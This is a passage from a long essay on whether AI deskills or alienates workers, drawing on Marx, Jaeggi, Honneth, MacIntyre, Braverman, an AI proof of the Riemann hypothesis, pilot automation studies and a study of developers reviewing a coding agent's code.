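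In *The Importance of Others*, Kandiyali uses these notes to work out what unalienated production would involve. People would develop and express their own abilities in their work. They would also want to meet someone else's need, and would know that the other person appreciated this. They would work freely, in the sense that they would willingly fit their work to what others need.

Kandiyali's examples include a doctor who treats patients diligently but only for money and reputation, and a doctor who also wants to help them. Both might cure the same people, but the second doctor and her patients share a purpose, and each completes something the other wanted. A hospital staffed entirely by doctors of the first kind could have excellent results, but its staff would have only private aims that happened to fit together.

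Suppose an AI system chooses the treatment and the second doctor signs the form. Her patient still recovers, but her abilities have played little part in it, and the patient has less to thank her for. On Kandiyali's account this is a loss, and public ownership of the AI would not prevent it. Not every delegated task is a loss on this account, because Kandiyali separates alienated labour from drudgery. Washing dishes is drudgery, but it isn't alienated if someone does it freely for people who are grateful. An AI system that wrote up the doctor's notes could therefore bring her closer to unalienated work by giving her more time with patients.

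Liberal philosophers object that people want different things. Someone might prefer two hours of alienated work and then tennis to four hours of fulfilling work that pays for the same tennis. A society that insisted on fulfilling work would favour those with a taste for it. Kandiyali accepts that the conflict with freedom of choice raises hard questions. The objection seems right about what governments should compel, but someone who freely chooses the alienated work can still lose something by it.

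### Does the theory need a fixed human nature?

Many critics think Marx's theory depends on a doubtful claim about the human essence. If free, conscious production is what makes people human, then a person who cares mostly about prayer or friendship seems defective as a human being. Bárzana replies that Marx meant nearly the opposite of a fixed nature. People can take an interest in anything and change how they live as a result, whereas a beaver will never study soil to improve its dams. This answers the objection, but it makes Marx's theory harder to use against AI, because a being with no fixed nature could presumably remake itself around AI too.

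The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi gives up the search for an essence. In *Alienation* (published in German in 2005), she treats alienation as a failure to make one's life and institutions one's own. One of her examples is a young academic who takes his first job, marries partly for tax reasons, has a child and moves to a suburb. Each step is sensible and nobody forces him, yet he comes to feel that his life has simply happened to him. For Jaeggi, his trouble is that he can no longer take part in his life as something he shapes and could change, not that he has betrayed a true self.

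The same test applies to institutions. Suppose a university's lecturers decide to let AI mark first-year essays, know why they did so, and could go back to marking themselves. On Jaeggi's account, they need not have lost anything. But if each lecturer uses the system only because the others do, and no committee feels able to stop it, marking has become something that happens to them, however fair the marks are. People in Lambiotte's model who stay dependent on AI by copying one another are in much the same position.

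Jaeggi may not be able to do without a standard, though. A lecturer who is delighted never to mark another essay may say that she has made the new arrangement her own, and anyone who disagrees needs some view of what lecturers ought to care about. Bárzana instead counts Jaeggi among those who put too much weight on how work feels. That seems unfair, because a contented lecturer who could do nothing to change the system would still fail Jaeggi's test.

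### Understanding one's institutions

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh imagines an oracle that is never wrong telling you that your society has become perfectly just. An algorithm now shares out benefits and burdens and administers the laws, but it is too complex for anyone to understand. Many people feel that something is still wrong, and Vredenburgh argues that they are right.

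Her reasoning draws on Hegel, for whom people are fully free only if they can see their institutions as worth supporting. People inevitably support, oppose or feel indifferent to the institutions that govern their lives. Their attitude is their own only if it rests on reasons they can grasp, so they need to understand what makes the institutions good or bad. They also need this understanding to carry out their roles. A teacher's contract can't cover every situation, so she has to rely on her own sense of what the school is for. Explanations are therefore part of living freely, as well as useful for appealing against mistakes.

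Vredenburgh thinks that much of the concern about AI systems whose workings even experts cannot explain is misdirected. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. To see what was wrong, people needed to know that the system treated any error in the paperwork as a failure to cooperate, but they did not need to see the code.

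Vredenburgh is more worried about isolation and control. Online platforms divide work into tiny tasks, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same taxi driver, and give them to people who rarely meet. People who label images may not know that they are helping to build a database, or what it is for, and they have few colleagues to ask. AI can also tie an institution to a small set of goals on a large scale. Vredenburgh compares this to American schools where standardised tests have narrowed what teachers can do, so that the system seems to be beyond the control of the people in it.

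The main difficulty is that large economies were always hard to understand. Vredenburgh grants that prices let people act on information without knowing where it came from, and few shoppers feel unfree because they can't explain the price of coffee. She asks only that explanations be available, which is reasonable, and AI may help to provide them. An employee who would never have read her pension rules can now ask a chatbot what they mean. Whether AI makes institutions easier or harder to understand therefore depends on whether the people who run them disclose their rules and aims, and whether chatbots explain them correctly.

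### Recognition from colleagues

Axel Honneth, another German philosopher in Hegel's tradition, argues that people need recognition from others to build self-respect and self-esteem. One important kind of recognition is esteem for what they contribute, and work is one of the main places where adults get it.

AI could interfere with this by leaving a person with less control, duller tasks or less to be proud of. It could also remove the occasions on which colleagues notice one another's efforts, a loss called second-order alienation. When the coordinator at Southmead watched the new midwife's stitching, the midwife also learned that a senior colleague thought her worth the time. A junior programmer who asks an AI system for help may get a better explanation than her senior would have given, but nobody at work has seen her struggle or improve.

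Workplaces were never very good at giving people recognition, however. Cleaners and care workers do essential work for little esteem. Many people have found it humiliating to ask a senior colleague for help, and an AI system that answers patiently may be a relief to them. In Gallup's surveys, most people who use AI frequently reported no change in how much they collaborate. Honneth rejects the idea that technology determines such outcomes, and his theory doesn't require it. For example, a hospital could use the hours that AI saves to hold more joint ward rounds or to cut staff.

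### Goods that exist only in taking part

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who would rather have sweets. The adult offers sweets for playing and more for winning. While the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to enjoy a clever combination or a hard-fought endgame, and then cheating would only deprive him of what he enjoys.

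MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because there are many other ways to get them. The pleasures of a good game are internal goods. People can get these only through chess or something like it, and can recognise them only with some experience of playing. External goods such as money and fame usually go to one person at another's expense. When someone excels at a practice, by contrast, everyone in it gains, because they now know more about what is possible. Practices need institutions, such as chess clubs and hospitals, to survive. But institutions handle money and status, so there is always a risk that they will sacrifice the practice for these.

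AI can provide many external goods without the internal ones. A student who submits an AI-written essay gets the grade but not the experience of finding out what she thinks. MacIntyre would count this as a loss even if the essay were excellent, the AI were public property, and everyone understood and approved of the arrangement.

Shannon Vallor makes a related argument about character in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Virtues such as honesty and compassion depend on moral skills, which people develop by practising them in situations that call for them. If machines take over those situations, people may fail to develop the skills. Vallor's cases include automated weapons and robots that look after the sick and elderly. The same could happen to a manager who lets AI write every difficult message. Her staff may get kinder messages than before, but she may never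 learn to give someone bad news face to face.

Nobody has yet measured moral deskilling of this kind, and Vallor presents it as a risk, with moral upskilling also possible. People can also learn compassion in many places besides work. Internal goods are destroyed when people stop taking part, and chess suggests that these goods can survive superior machines. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but chess has since become more popular, and players use computers to study.

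Chess is an easy case, though, because nobody outside the game depends on the moves. Medicine exists for patients, and a patient with a tumour would rightly refuse to accept a less accurate diagnosis just so that a doctor could keep the satisfaction of making it. When a practice serves outsiders, its internal goods are a reason to look for ways of working that keep people involved, but they can't justify much harm to the people it serves.

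### The case for handing abilities over

Supporters of what is sometimes called liberatory alienation accept that handing abilities to machines can be painful, but think it is often worth it. They think Marx was wrong to make productive work so central to being human. People have always avoided toil when they could, and someone who used to wash clothes by hand did not lose part of herself when she got a washing machine. Societies have given up many admirable skills and found others. Defining humanity by its work also leaves out people who are too old or ill to work.

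They take the same view of mental work. If a machine can write a competent report, perhaps writing one was never what made a person human. The writer can leave the mechanical part to the machine and spend her time on love, play, beauty and deciding what she wants. People partly create this new self as they let go of the old one, rather than returning to a hidden essence. The change may hurt the first generation, who spent years acquiring the skills, but still free their grandchildren. If machines also end scarcity, people will have less reason to exploit one another, which should weaken the estrangement that Marx described.

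This is a strong case against treating every lost skill as a tragedy. Machines may become creative too, but people can keep an activity for themselves even if a machine does it better, as they do with singing. However, someone who loses her job to AI is free to redefine herself only if she still has an income, so the benefit depends on politics, as supporters of this argument acknowledge. The abilities that are supposed to remain may also depend on the ones people hand over. People often work out what they think while writing a report, and those who never learn to do routine work may not become able to do the rest.

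The philosopher John Danaher thinks losing work could be good for people, but in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that much of life's meaning comes from the link between what people do and what happens as a result, such as a cured disease or a solved problem. Machines break this link if they produce the results. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and Sven Nyholm connect this to achievement. Someone who presses a button and gets a cure has helped to bring about something valuable, but she has achieved little, because her effort and skill hardly explain the cure.

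Danaher's answer is partly that people can look for achievement elsewhere, especially in games in a broad sense, where they value the skill and effort more than the outcome. That might be enough for many people. But a game of cancer research, played after machines have found the cures, would lack what made the original research worth doing. Still, few people would put a researcher's sense of purpose ahead of patients' lives. The severed link between people's work and its results is best understood as a real loss that comes with a good outcome.

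### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test of these ideas because AI's results there are so good. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, lists some of them. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and hundreds of other results followed in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

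Alpöge found the proof, which is 17 million lines long, with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof within a day, but that nobody has read it through. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note with the proof and held back a 250,000-page written version, which he considered slop. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

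Mathematicians had long ago proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. That alone makes "empty triumph" too harsh. But the proof doesn't provide the understanding that William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought was the purpose of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought mathematicians were uneasy about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it.

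Thurston also described understanding as something that groups maintain. One specialist can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and sketches. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. Much of what the specialists know never reaches the paper. Newcomers who learn from the written record tend to take it literally. Formal machinery then gradually displaces the ideas behind it unless younger mathematicians rediscover them, so a group's shared competence can decay even as its literature grows.

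*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) cautions that people often quote Thurston without the context. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. They answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had avoided the issue of reliability and the need for proofs in the written record. The Riemann proof has the reliability that Jaffe and Quinn wanted but so far almost none of the understanding that Thurston wanted, which makes it a clearer example of the difference between the two than anything available in 1994.

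Terence Tao expected such a separation before the autumn's results. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that solving problems, training students and building theories used to go together, so mathematicians could pursue one and make progress on the others. AI can separate them. A result still has to be explained, accepted by other mathematicians and included in textbooks before it becomes part of the subject, and Tao thinks the last of these stages is the most valuable. He expects AI to get better at explaining, but warns that smooth prose can hide where the difficulty lies. As a young man, he learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers.

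### What mathematicians say they have lost

In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. This is MacIntyre's point, and it applies better to people who value doing mathematics than to people who need its results. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, describes how new mathematics in the 2000s allowed hospital scanners to build images from far fewer measurements, which spared many children sedation. Those children would have benefited just as much if a machine had found the method.

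De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should let people see for themselves why a claim is true, without having to trust anyone. Formal proofs do part of this. McBurnett, who does not claim to understand OpenAI's proofs, downloaded the ones in Lean and checked their consistency on his own computer, so he no longer has to take the company's word that the steps follow. But the check doesn't give him an idea he could use on another problem.

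Others see mainly a change of role. Cutts writes that mathematicians have been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI may leave them only as astronomers. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that they should now earn credit for judging which questions and answers matter. Nestor Guillen of New York University expects people to keep solving problems, just as they keep dancing and writing poetry, which is close to the liberatory view. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental work. If he is right, supporters of liberatory alienation can't argue that machines take only mechanical work, and have to rely instead on people's freedom to carry on anyway. These views come from people who chose to write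 or give interviews, and nobody has surveyed the profession since October.

The philosophical accounts largely agree that something is lost when a proof is unreadable. They differ more on whether anything is lost if AI learns to explain its proofs so well that any specialist can follow them in an afternoon.

| Account | What mathematicians would lose | What they would keep or gain |
|---|---|---|
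| Marx, as Kandiyali reads him | Much of the chance to meet one another's need for understanding | Time to teach people who want to learn |
| Jaeggi | Nothing, if they can still choose the questions and change how the field works | More ideas to take up and rework |
| Honneth | Esteem for finding proofs, and some of the conversations in which colleagues show it | Esteem for teaching and good judgement |
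| MacIntyre and Vallor | The experience of discovery, and the patience and honesty it demands | The pleasure of understanding |
| Danaher | Credit for the results | Achievement in learning hard mathematics |
| Liberatory alienation | The status that came with being first | Freedom to do mathematics for its own sake |

Vredenburgh's account concerns institutions, so she need not object to an obscure theorem. Her account would apply if mathematicians could no longer tell how their field decides what to publish or whom to reward. For now, they are arguing about how it should make those decisions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether its rules cover a proof found with AI. Marx's concern with ownership applies more directly. Anyone may use the theorem, but Alpöge found it with a model that Anthropic had not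 released, and Tao notes that companies keep the inner workings of such models secret. A university department can't use such a model to look for theorems unless a company gives it access.

Some habits already help mathematicians make AI's work their own, in Jaeggi's sense. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, looks for flaws in AI's arguments, traces their sources and rewrites them in his own words. But Hairer learned to do mathematics before AI could do it for him. According to Nautilus, AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors used to give to doctoral students. A student could still work on one of these without AI, as a chess player studies a position that a computer has already solved. She might learn as much as her supervisor once did, but her university would have to be willing to give her a doctorate for it.

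## How far does the comparison with industrial workers hold?

Mathematicians can mostly choose how they use AI, whereas industrial workers seldom had such a choice about machines. Critics of AI often cite the history of those workers as a warning. In the strongest version of this warning, employers took control of what skilled workers knew, and the workers lost their skills and much of their bargaining power. How well this applies to AI depends partly on whether it is an accurate account of what happened in industry.

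### Braverman's argument

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, built his case on the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who began studying machine shops in 1880. By Taylor's count, a machinist at a lathe had to set twelve variables, including the cutting tool, its speed and the depth of the cut. The machinist relied on experience, and his employer knew only roughly how long a job should take. Over 26 years Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it instead of their own judgement.

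Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's system. Managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They move the planning to a separate office, because, as Taylor put it, "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". They then use their monopoly of this knowledge to dictate each step. Taylor wanted to cut labour costs as well as save time. He wrote that his system would not reach its full potential until cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Such men are also easier to replace, so they have less bargaining power.

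Part of the loss was collective. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London once ran their own mathematical, historical and flower-growing societies. Braverman argued that the crafts had connected working people with science until managers and engineers took over the technical side of the work.

Taylor answered his critics that under his system a labourer could do much of what a machinist used to do, and the machinist could become a foreman. Braverman replied that this looked convincing only while industry was growing and drawing people in from farms. In his account, the newcomers had never known the older way, so they took the simplified jobs as given. A few promotions hid a general decline in skill, and over the generations people forgot what "skilled" had once meant.

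### What historians and sociologists found

In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, de Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015) classified the occupations of more than 30,000 men in 26 parishes between 1550 and 1850 to test whether English work became less skilled. The share of men in unskilled work rose from about 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% in the early nineteenth. The rise seems to support Braverman, although it was smallest in the areas with the most industry.

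| Main activity of the parish in 1831 | Rise in the chance of unskilled work, 1550–99 to 1800–50 |
|---|---|
| Farming | 30 percentage points |
| Mixed | 26 points |
| Shops and handicrafts | about 13 points |
| Industry | 5 points (could be chance) |

Much of the rise also came before there were factories. Early clergymen often left out a man's occupation, and they may have been more likely to do so for labourers, which would make later generations look less skilled by comparison. De Pleijt and Weisdorf therefore looked at eight parishes, using only years when at least 95% of men had a recorded occupation. Unskilled work still rose by about 22 points, but about 17 of those points came before 1700. In farming, a likely cause was that fewer people came to hold more of the land, so hired labourers replaced smallholders. Weavers, tanners and smiths did decline in two of the largest parishes,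 while machine builders and similar trades grew modestly. The records cover only men, so they miss the women who spun thread at home, whose work was among the first that machines took over.

VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes a later study of steam engines. Researchers classified the occupations of 2.6 million men in the early nineteenth century and found fewer unskilled workers, and more engineers and machine makers, in counties with more engines. To test whether the engines caused this difference, they used the location of underground coal, because engines were common where there was coal and coal had not previously made a county richer or better educated. They estimated that going from no engines to one for every 2,500 people reduced the unskilled share by 13 percentage points, and they suggest that farm labourers were moving up into factory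 work. However, schooling and literacy did not improve.

Sociologists tested the argument against evidence from the twentieth century. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised its theory, evidence and methods, focusing on computerised clerical work. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) estimates that the average American job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. Because this estimate gives each occupation the same rating in both years, it can't detect a loss of skill within an occupation. On that question, Adler relies on a review by Kenneth Spenner, which found no study showing a long-run decline. In a 1967 survey, 53% of workers whose machines had changed said that their job now needed more skill, and 7% said less. But there were only 170 of these workers, and all of them had kept their jobs. An employer who simplifies a job may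 well replace the person doing it, so the survey could have missed workers whose jobs came to need less skill.

Case studies give a more mixed picture. Adler describes a review of 197 of them, some supporting Braverman and others contradicting him. Most covered short periods and stressed what managers intended, which may not be what happened. Some large-scale evidence also supports Braverman. Kunst's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* uses data from more than 150 countries and finds that production workers' jobs in manufacturing have become less skilled over more than six decades. As a result, people with little schooling have fewer factory jobs in which they can learn something valuable.

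These findings are compatible, because factory jobs can become simpler while a country's average skill level rises, if enough people move into offices and laboratories. The averages also depend on what counts as skill, which *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) calls a slippery concept. A scale based on years of schooling rates farmers as low-skilled, and they fell from 20% of American workers to 2% between 1900 and 1970. Yet Braverman considered farming the most widespread craft, since a farming family also did some of the work of a smith, a carpenter and a butcher. An average of this kind also would not reflect the end of the weavers' mathematical society. The findings are strong evidence against the claim that machines made working people less skilled overall, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that particular groups lost shared abilities and that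 new jobs for other people did not make up for that loss.

### Where AI at work follows the same pattern

Braverman's followers have begun to apply his ideas to AI, for instance in Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*. The resemblance is close in some ways. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer-support system, and the company behind it collected its best workers' methods, much as Taylor did. But its agents could ignore the system's suggestions, whereas Taylor's machinists had to follow his instructions.

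Some employers also require people to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would cover it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

Monitoring is another similarity. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes how later theorists developed Braverman's account of control. One of them, Richard Edwards, wrote about technical control, in which machinery sets the pace of work, as on an assembly line. Keystroke tracking and screen monitoring brought technical control into offices. AI could extend it, because a system that drafts a lawyer's letters can also record which drafts she changed and how long she took.

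Bargaining power may weaken too, though not for everyone. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models office jobs that language models can largely do. In the model, people who specialise in processing information leave these jobs and lose pay, while those better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more.

None of this shows that employers adopt AI in order to control people. Deranty and Corbin list surveillance and control among several motives, along with cutting costs and producing more. Adler made a similar point about machine tools. It is easy to find managers who wanted to deskill their workers, but very hard to show that they cared more about this than about how well the machines performed. Workers who stop practising a skill may lose it whatever the employer's motive.

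### What American jobs now require

If AI is simplifying jobs as Taylor did, descriptions of those jobs should change. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, looked for such changes in O*NET, an American database that rates occupations on about 120 abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge. They scored each capability by multiplying the level a job requires by the capability's importance to that job, then compared scores from around 2011 and 2025. They also estimated each capability's exposure to AI, once from language models' scores on 383 benchmarks and once from the number of related AI publications.

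Within an occupation, requirements rose slightly more for capabilities more exposed to AI. A quarter-point more exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a rise of about half a percentage point. But when Cantarella and colleagues combined all of an occupation's requirements, the same difference in exposure between occupations went with a relative fall of 3.5 points using benchmarks and 6.5 points using publications. They conclude that jobs are becoming narrower and more specialised. Braverman's machinist also ended up with a narrower job, but Braverman expected the remaining tasks to need less skill.

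Neither result is very secure. If one looks only at the level of skill a job needs, and not at the skill's importance, the rise within occupations shrinks by more than half on the benchmark measure and disappears on the other. The overall decline comes from a single combined score, so a job that now needs a little less of everything could look the same as a job that needs fewer things. The publication measure ranks stamina as the capability most exposed to AI, perhaps partly because the search terms for it included "sustained performance", a phrase that could easily describe software. ChatGPT appeared near the end of the period, and O*NET does not update every occupation each year, so some of the latest ratings may be older than ChatGPT.

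Even perfect ratings would describe jobs rather than workers, who may keep a skill their job no longer requires. Requirements and skills can also move in opposite directions. A hospital might demand better judgement from its junior doctors while giving them fewer chances to develop it. The English occupational records have the same limitation. Changes in job requirements are best treated as early signs of what people will get to practise at work.

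### Differences between AI and the factory

Taylor's machinists had to follow the slide rule, but people often use chatbots because they want to. Later theorists of work would reply that people can be controlled even when they act willingly. Qin and Cheon describe Michael Burawoy's study of a machine shop where workers enjoyed treating their quotas as a game to beat, and so worked harder for the firm without being forced. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, similarly focuses on people's surroundings, describing "capacity-hostile environments" where AI gets in the way of developing human abilities. These arguments are convincing for a programmer whose deadlines assume that she uses AI, but less so for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Even a limited choice can protect skill. About half of the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment kept their understanding by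 asking questions or writing code themselves, an option that Taylor deliberately took away from machinists.

A good deal of AI use also happens outside any job. A man who has a chatbot write his apology to a friend isn't selling anyone his labour, and no employer gains if he gets worse at apologising. Braverman's main explanation of why skills decline doesn't cover him. A later chapter of his book comes closer, describing how families that bought what they used to make gradually lost the ability to make it, without an employer causing the loss. AI companies may likewise earn more from customers who can't manage without them. But factory workers could join a union and bargain with their employer, while people who rely on AI in their friendships have no equivalent.

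Industrial history seems too reassuring a guide because AI can do so many kinds of work. Farm labourers could move up into factory trades because steam engines could not build or repair themselves. Adler suggested that automation tends to raise skill because engineers automate the easiest functions first and leave people with the harder ones. In 1990 he wrote that the intellectual, social and creative parts of skilled work were well beyond any machine, but this is no longer true of much intellectual work. Deranty and Corbin cite economists who expect AI to automate highly skilled jobs, while cleaners and gardeners are safer because dexterity is hard to automate. Workers can also move down, and Cantarella and colleagues cite research showing that after the technology bust, highly skilled workers increasingly took less skilled jobs and pushed out less educated people.

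Displaced workers still have some options. Freund and Mann's results suggest that people who are good with customers will do better, and METR's staff found AI models poor at designing useful evaluations. These options may not last, though, and someone who is excellent at checking invoices may be bad at calming an angry customer.

AI also differs from industrial machinery in who can check the work. A draper could judge a roll of machine-made cloth without knowing how to weave, but hardly any client can judge legal advice, and the people who can are mostly lawyers who learned by giving it. If AI takes over the work, it may also cut off the supply of people able to check it. This difference has exceptions on both sides. Some AI output, such as a formal proof, is easy to check by machine, and some industrial hazards were hard for ordinary people to detect. Victorian shoppers could not tell whether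 their bread contained alum, nor factory hands whether a boiler was about to burst, and Britain responded with public food analysts and boiler inspectors. But a food analyst was a chemist who had trained separately from the bakers he checked, so he could still do his job if bakers lost skill. In law, medicine and teaching, the checkers usually come from the same practice as the people they check, so the industrial precedent is much less reassuring there.

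Factories also brought workers together. Adler reads Marx as counting this among their progressive effects, because it gave people experience of acting together. It also helped that workers could see what was happening to them. Braverman quotes an ironmoulders' journal that described precisely how employers gathered up craft knowledge and handed it back as detailed instructions. In 1911 moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts struck against Taylor's methods, and from 1915 Congress barred stopwatch studies in government arsenals. People who use AI alone may not notice a gradual loss or know that others share it.

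People who work alone can still organise. Screenwriters often work alone, but in 2023 about 11,500 of them went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it. Doctors and lawyers already have professional bodies that can set rules. Students, and volunteers who answer questions online, are in a weaker position because few of them have an organisation that could bargain for them.

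When Taylor's machinists lost control of their knowledge, the planning office gained it. A union could in principle have hired one of the office's engineers to explain how to set a lathe. By contrast, when a firm hands its judgement to AI, its managers may understand the results no better than the staff do. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail argues that corporate decision-making is becoming a blind machine that even executives don't control. That overstates how much firms have delegated so far, but it identifies a real loss. The loss has little to do with who owns the product, because employees who took over a firm that had handed its judgement to AI would still not understand its decisions.

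Braverman cared about understanding as well as ownership, so this difference is one of degree. Complicated machinery also does not always destroy shared understanding. The Brooklyn Rail gives the counterexample of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where thousands of specialists each look after a small part of the apparatus but all know enough of the underlying physics to follow and question one another's work.

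### Which remedies carry over

The comparison holds best for bargaining over how employers introduce a technology. An agreement could let staff refuse to use AI for some tasks, limit what the employer records, and reserve hours in which juniors work without AI. This would protect skills only if workers made that a priority, and a union might reasonably prefer higher pay.

Industrial history also suggests that employers will not provide general education just because they use advanced machines. The spread of steam engines led to more mechanics but not more schooling. English children later got more schooling largely because Parliament required it, first for many of those who worked in factories and then for all. Firms that use AI similarly have little reason to teach beginners more than the job requires, so there is a good case for public funding or legal requirements for training.

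Independent inspection also applies to AI, with one change. Boiler inspectors did not need boilermakers to train them on the job, but someone who audits AI's medical or legal judgements needs experience making them. So a government that sets up an inspectorate would also have to make sure that enough people still do some of the work themselves.

Retraining people for more skilled work is a less reliable remedy than it was. It depended on machines being unable to do that work, and a paralegal who spends two years learning legal analysis may find that AI has become good at that too. Even in the industrial period, new trades for farm labourers did not help weavers who had lost their own.

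There are good reasons to want higher wages, shorter hours and wider ownership, and they can compensate people for lost income, but they don't restore understanding that a group has lost. Labour law also doesn't cover people's use of AI outside work. Schools can set rules for their pupils, but a government couldn't sensibly require adults to write personal messages, such as apologies, without AI.

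## Does the loss matter if AI keeps working, and can it be reversed?

There is little point in paying for inspectors, protected hours and public training if nobody needs the skills they preserve. Hardly anyone misses the slide rule now that calculators do its job. Supporters of AI can similarly argue that if it drafts contracts or reads scans well, people have better uses for the hours they would spend keeping up those skills. Gutoreva and colleagues accept part of this argument. They don't object to deskilling in itself, but think the danger is unstructured delegation, where people let AI weigh evidence without any settled habit of asking for reasons or other sources.

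The comparison with the calculator holds only if AI stays available and someone notices its errors, unless they are too rare to matter much. It also assumes that people need their skills only to get the work done, and not for other purposes such as keeping some influence over employers and governments.

### Who notices when the AI is wrong?

Engineers already faced this problem by the early 1980s. They were automating the routine control of chemical plants and power stations, leaving human operators to watch the system and take over in an emergency. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that these operators would have to do the hardest part of the job with little preparation.

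An operator who no longer controls the plant loses her skill at making fine adjustments. When she takes over, she may overcorrect, making the temperature swing back and forth around its target, and she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsiness is causing the swings. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do that.

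Monitoring an automated system is not much easier than taking over from it. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company has installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people do, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

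Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she thought the plants depended on skills that later operators would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get so little practice on the job.

Airline pilots are a good test of her argument because researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots this way, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with the mental side of flying, such as keeping track of their position without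 a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of more than 4,600 feet.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. Following the automation closely may therefore help preserve the skill, though some pilots may simply have been less attentive people. Mental skills fared worse than manual ones, which is bad news for users of AI, who mostly hand over mental work.

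Long experience doesn't seem to protect pilots much from losing their manual flying skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Pilots also don't necessarily know they are rusty. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

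Rusty skills can be fatal when automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew let the aircraft stall and never recovered it, and all 228 people on board died. Yet flying has become far safer since autopilots took over most of it, and the European Union's aviation regulator, in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), attributes a substantial share of the improvement to automation. An airline with good autopilots and out-of-practice pilots may well be safer than one with skilled pilots and no autopilots. Bainbridge's argument therefore supports paying for the skills that automation still requires, but it is a poor reason to do without automation.

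### Supervising AI agents

Software developers now supervise AI agents much as operators supervised chemical plants. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed all the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

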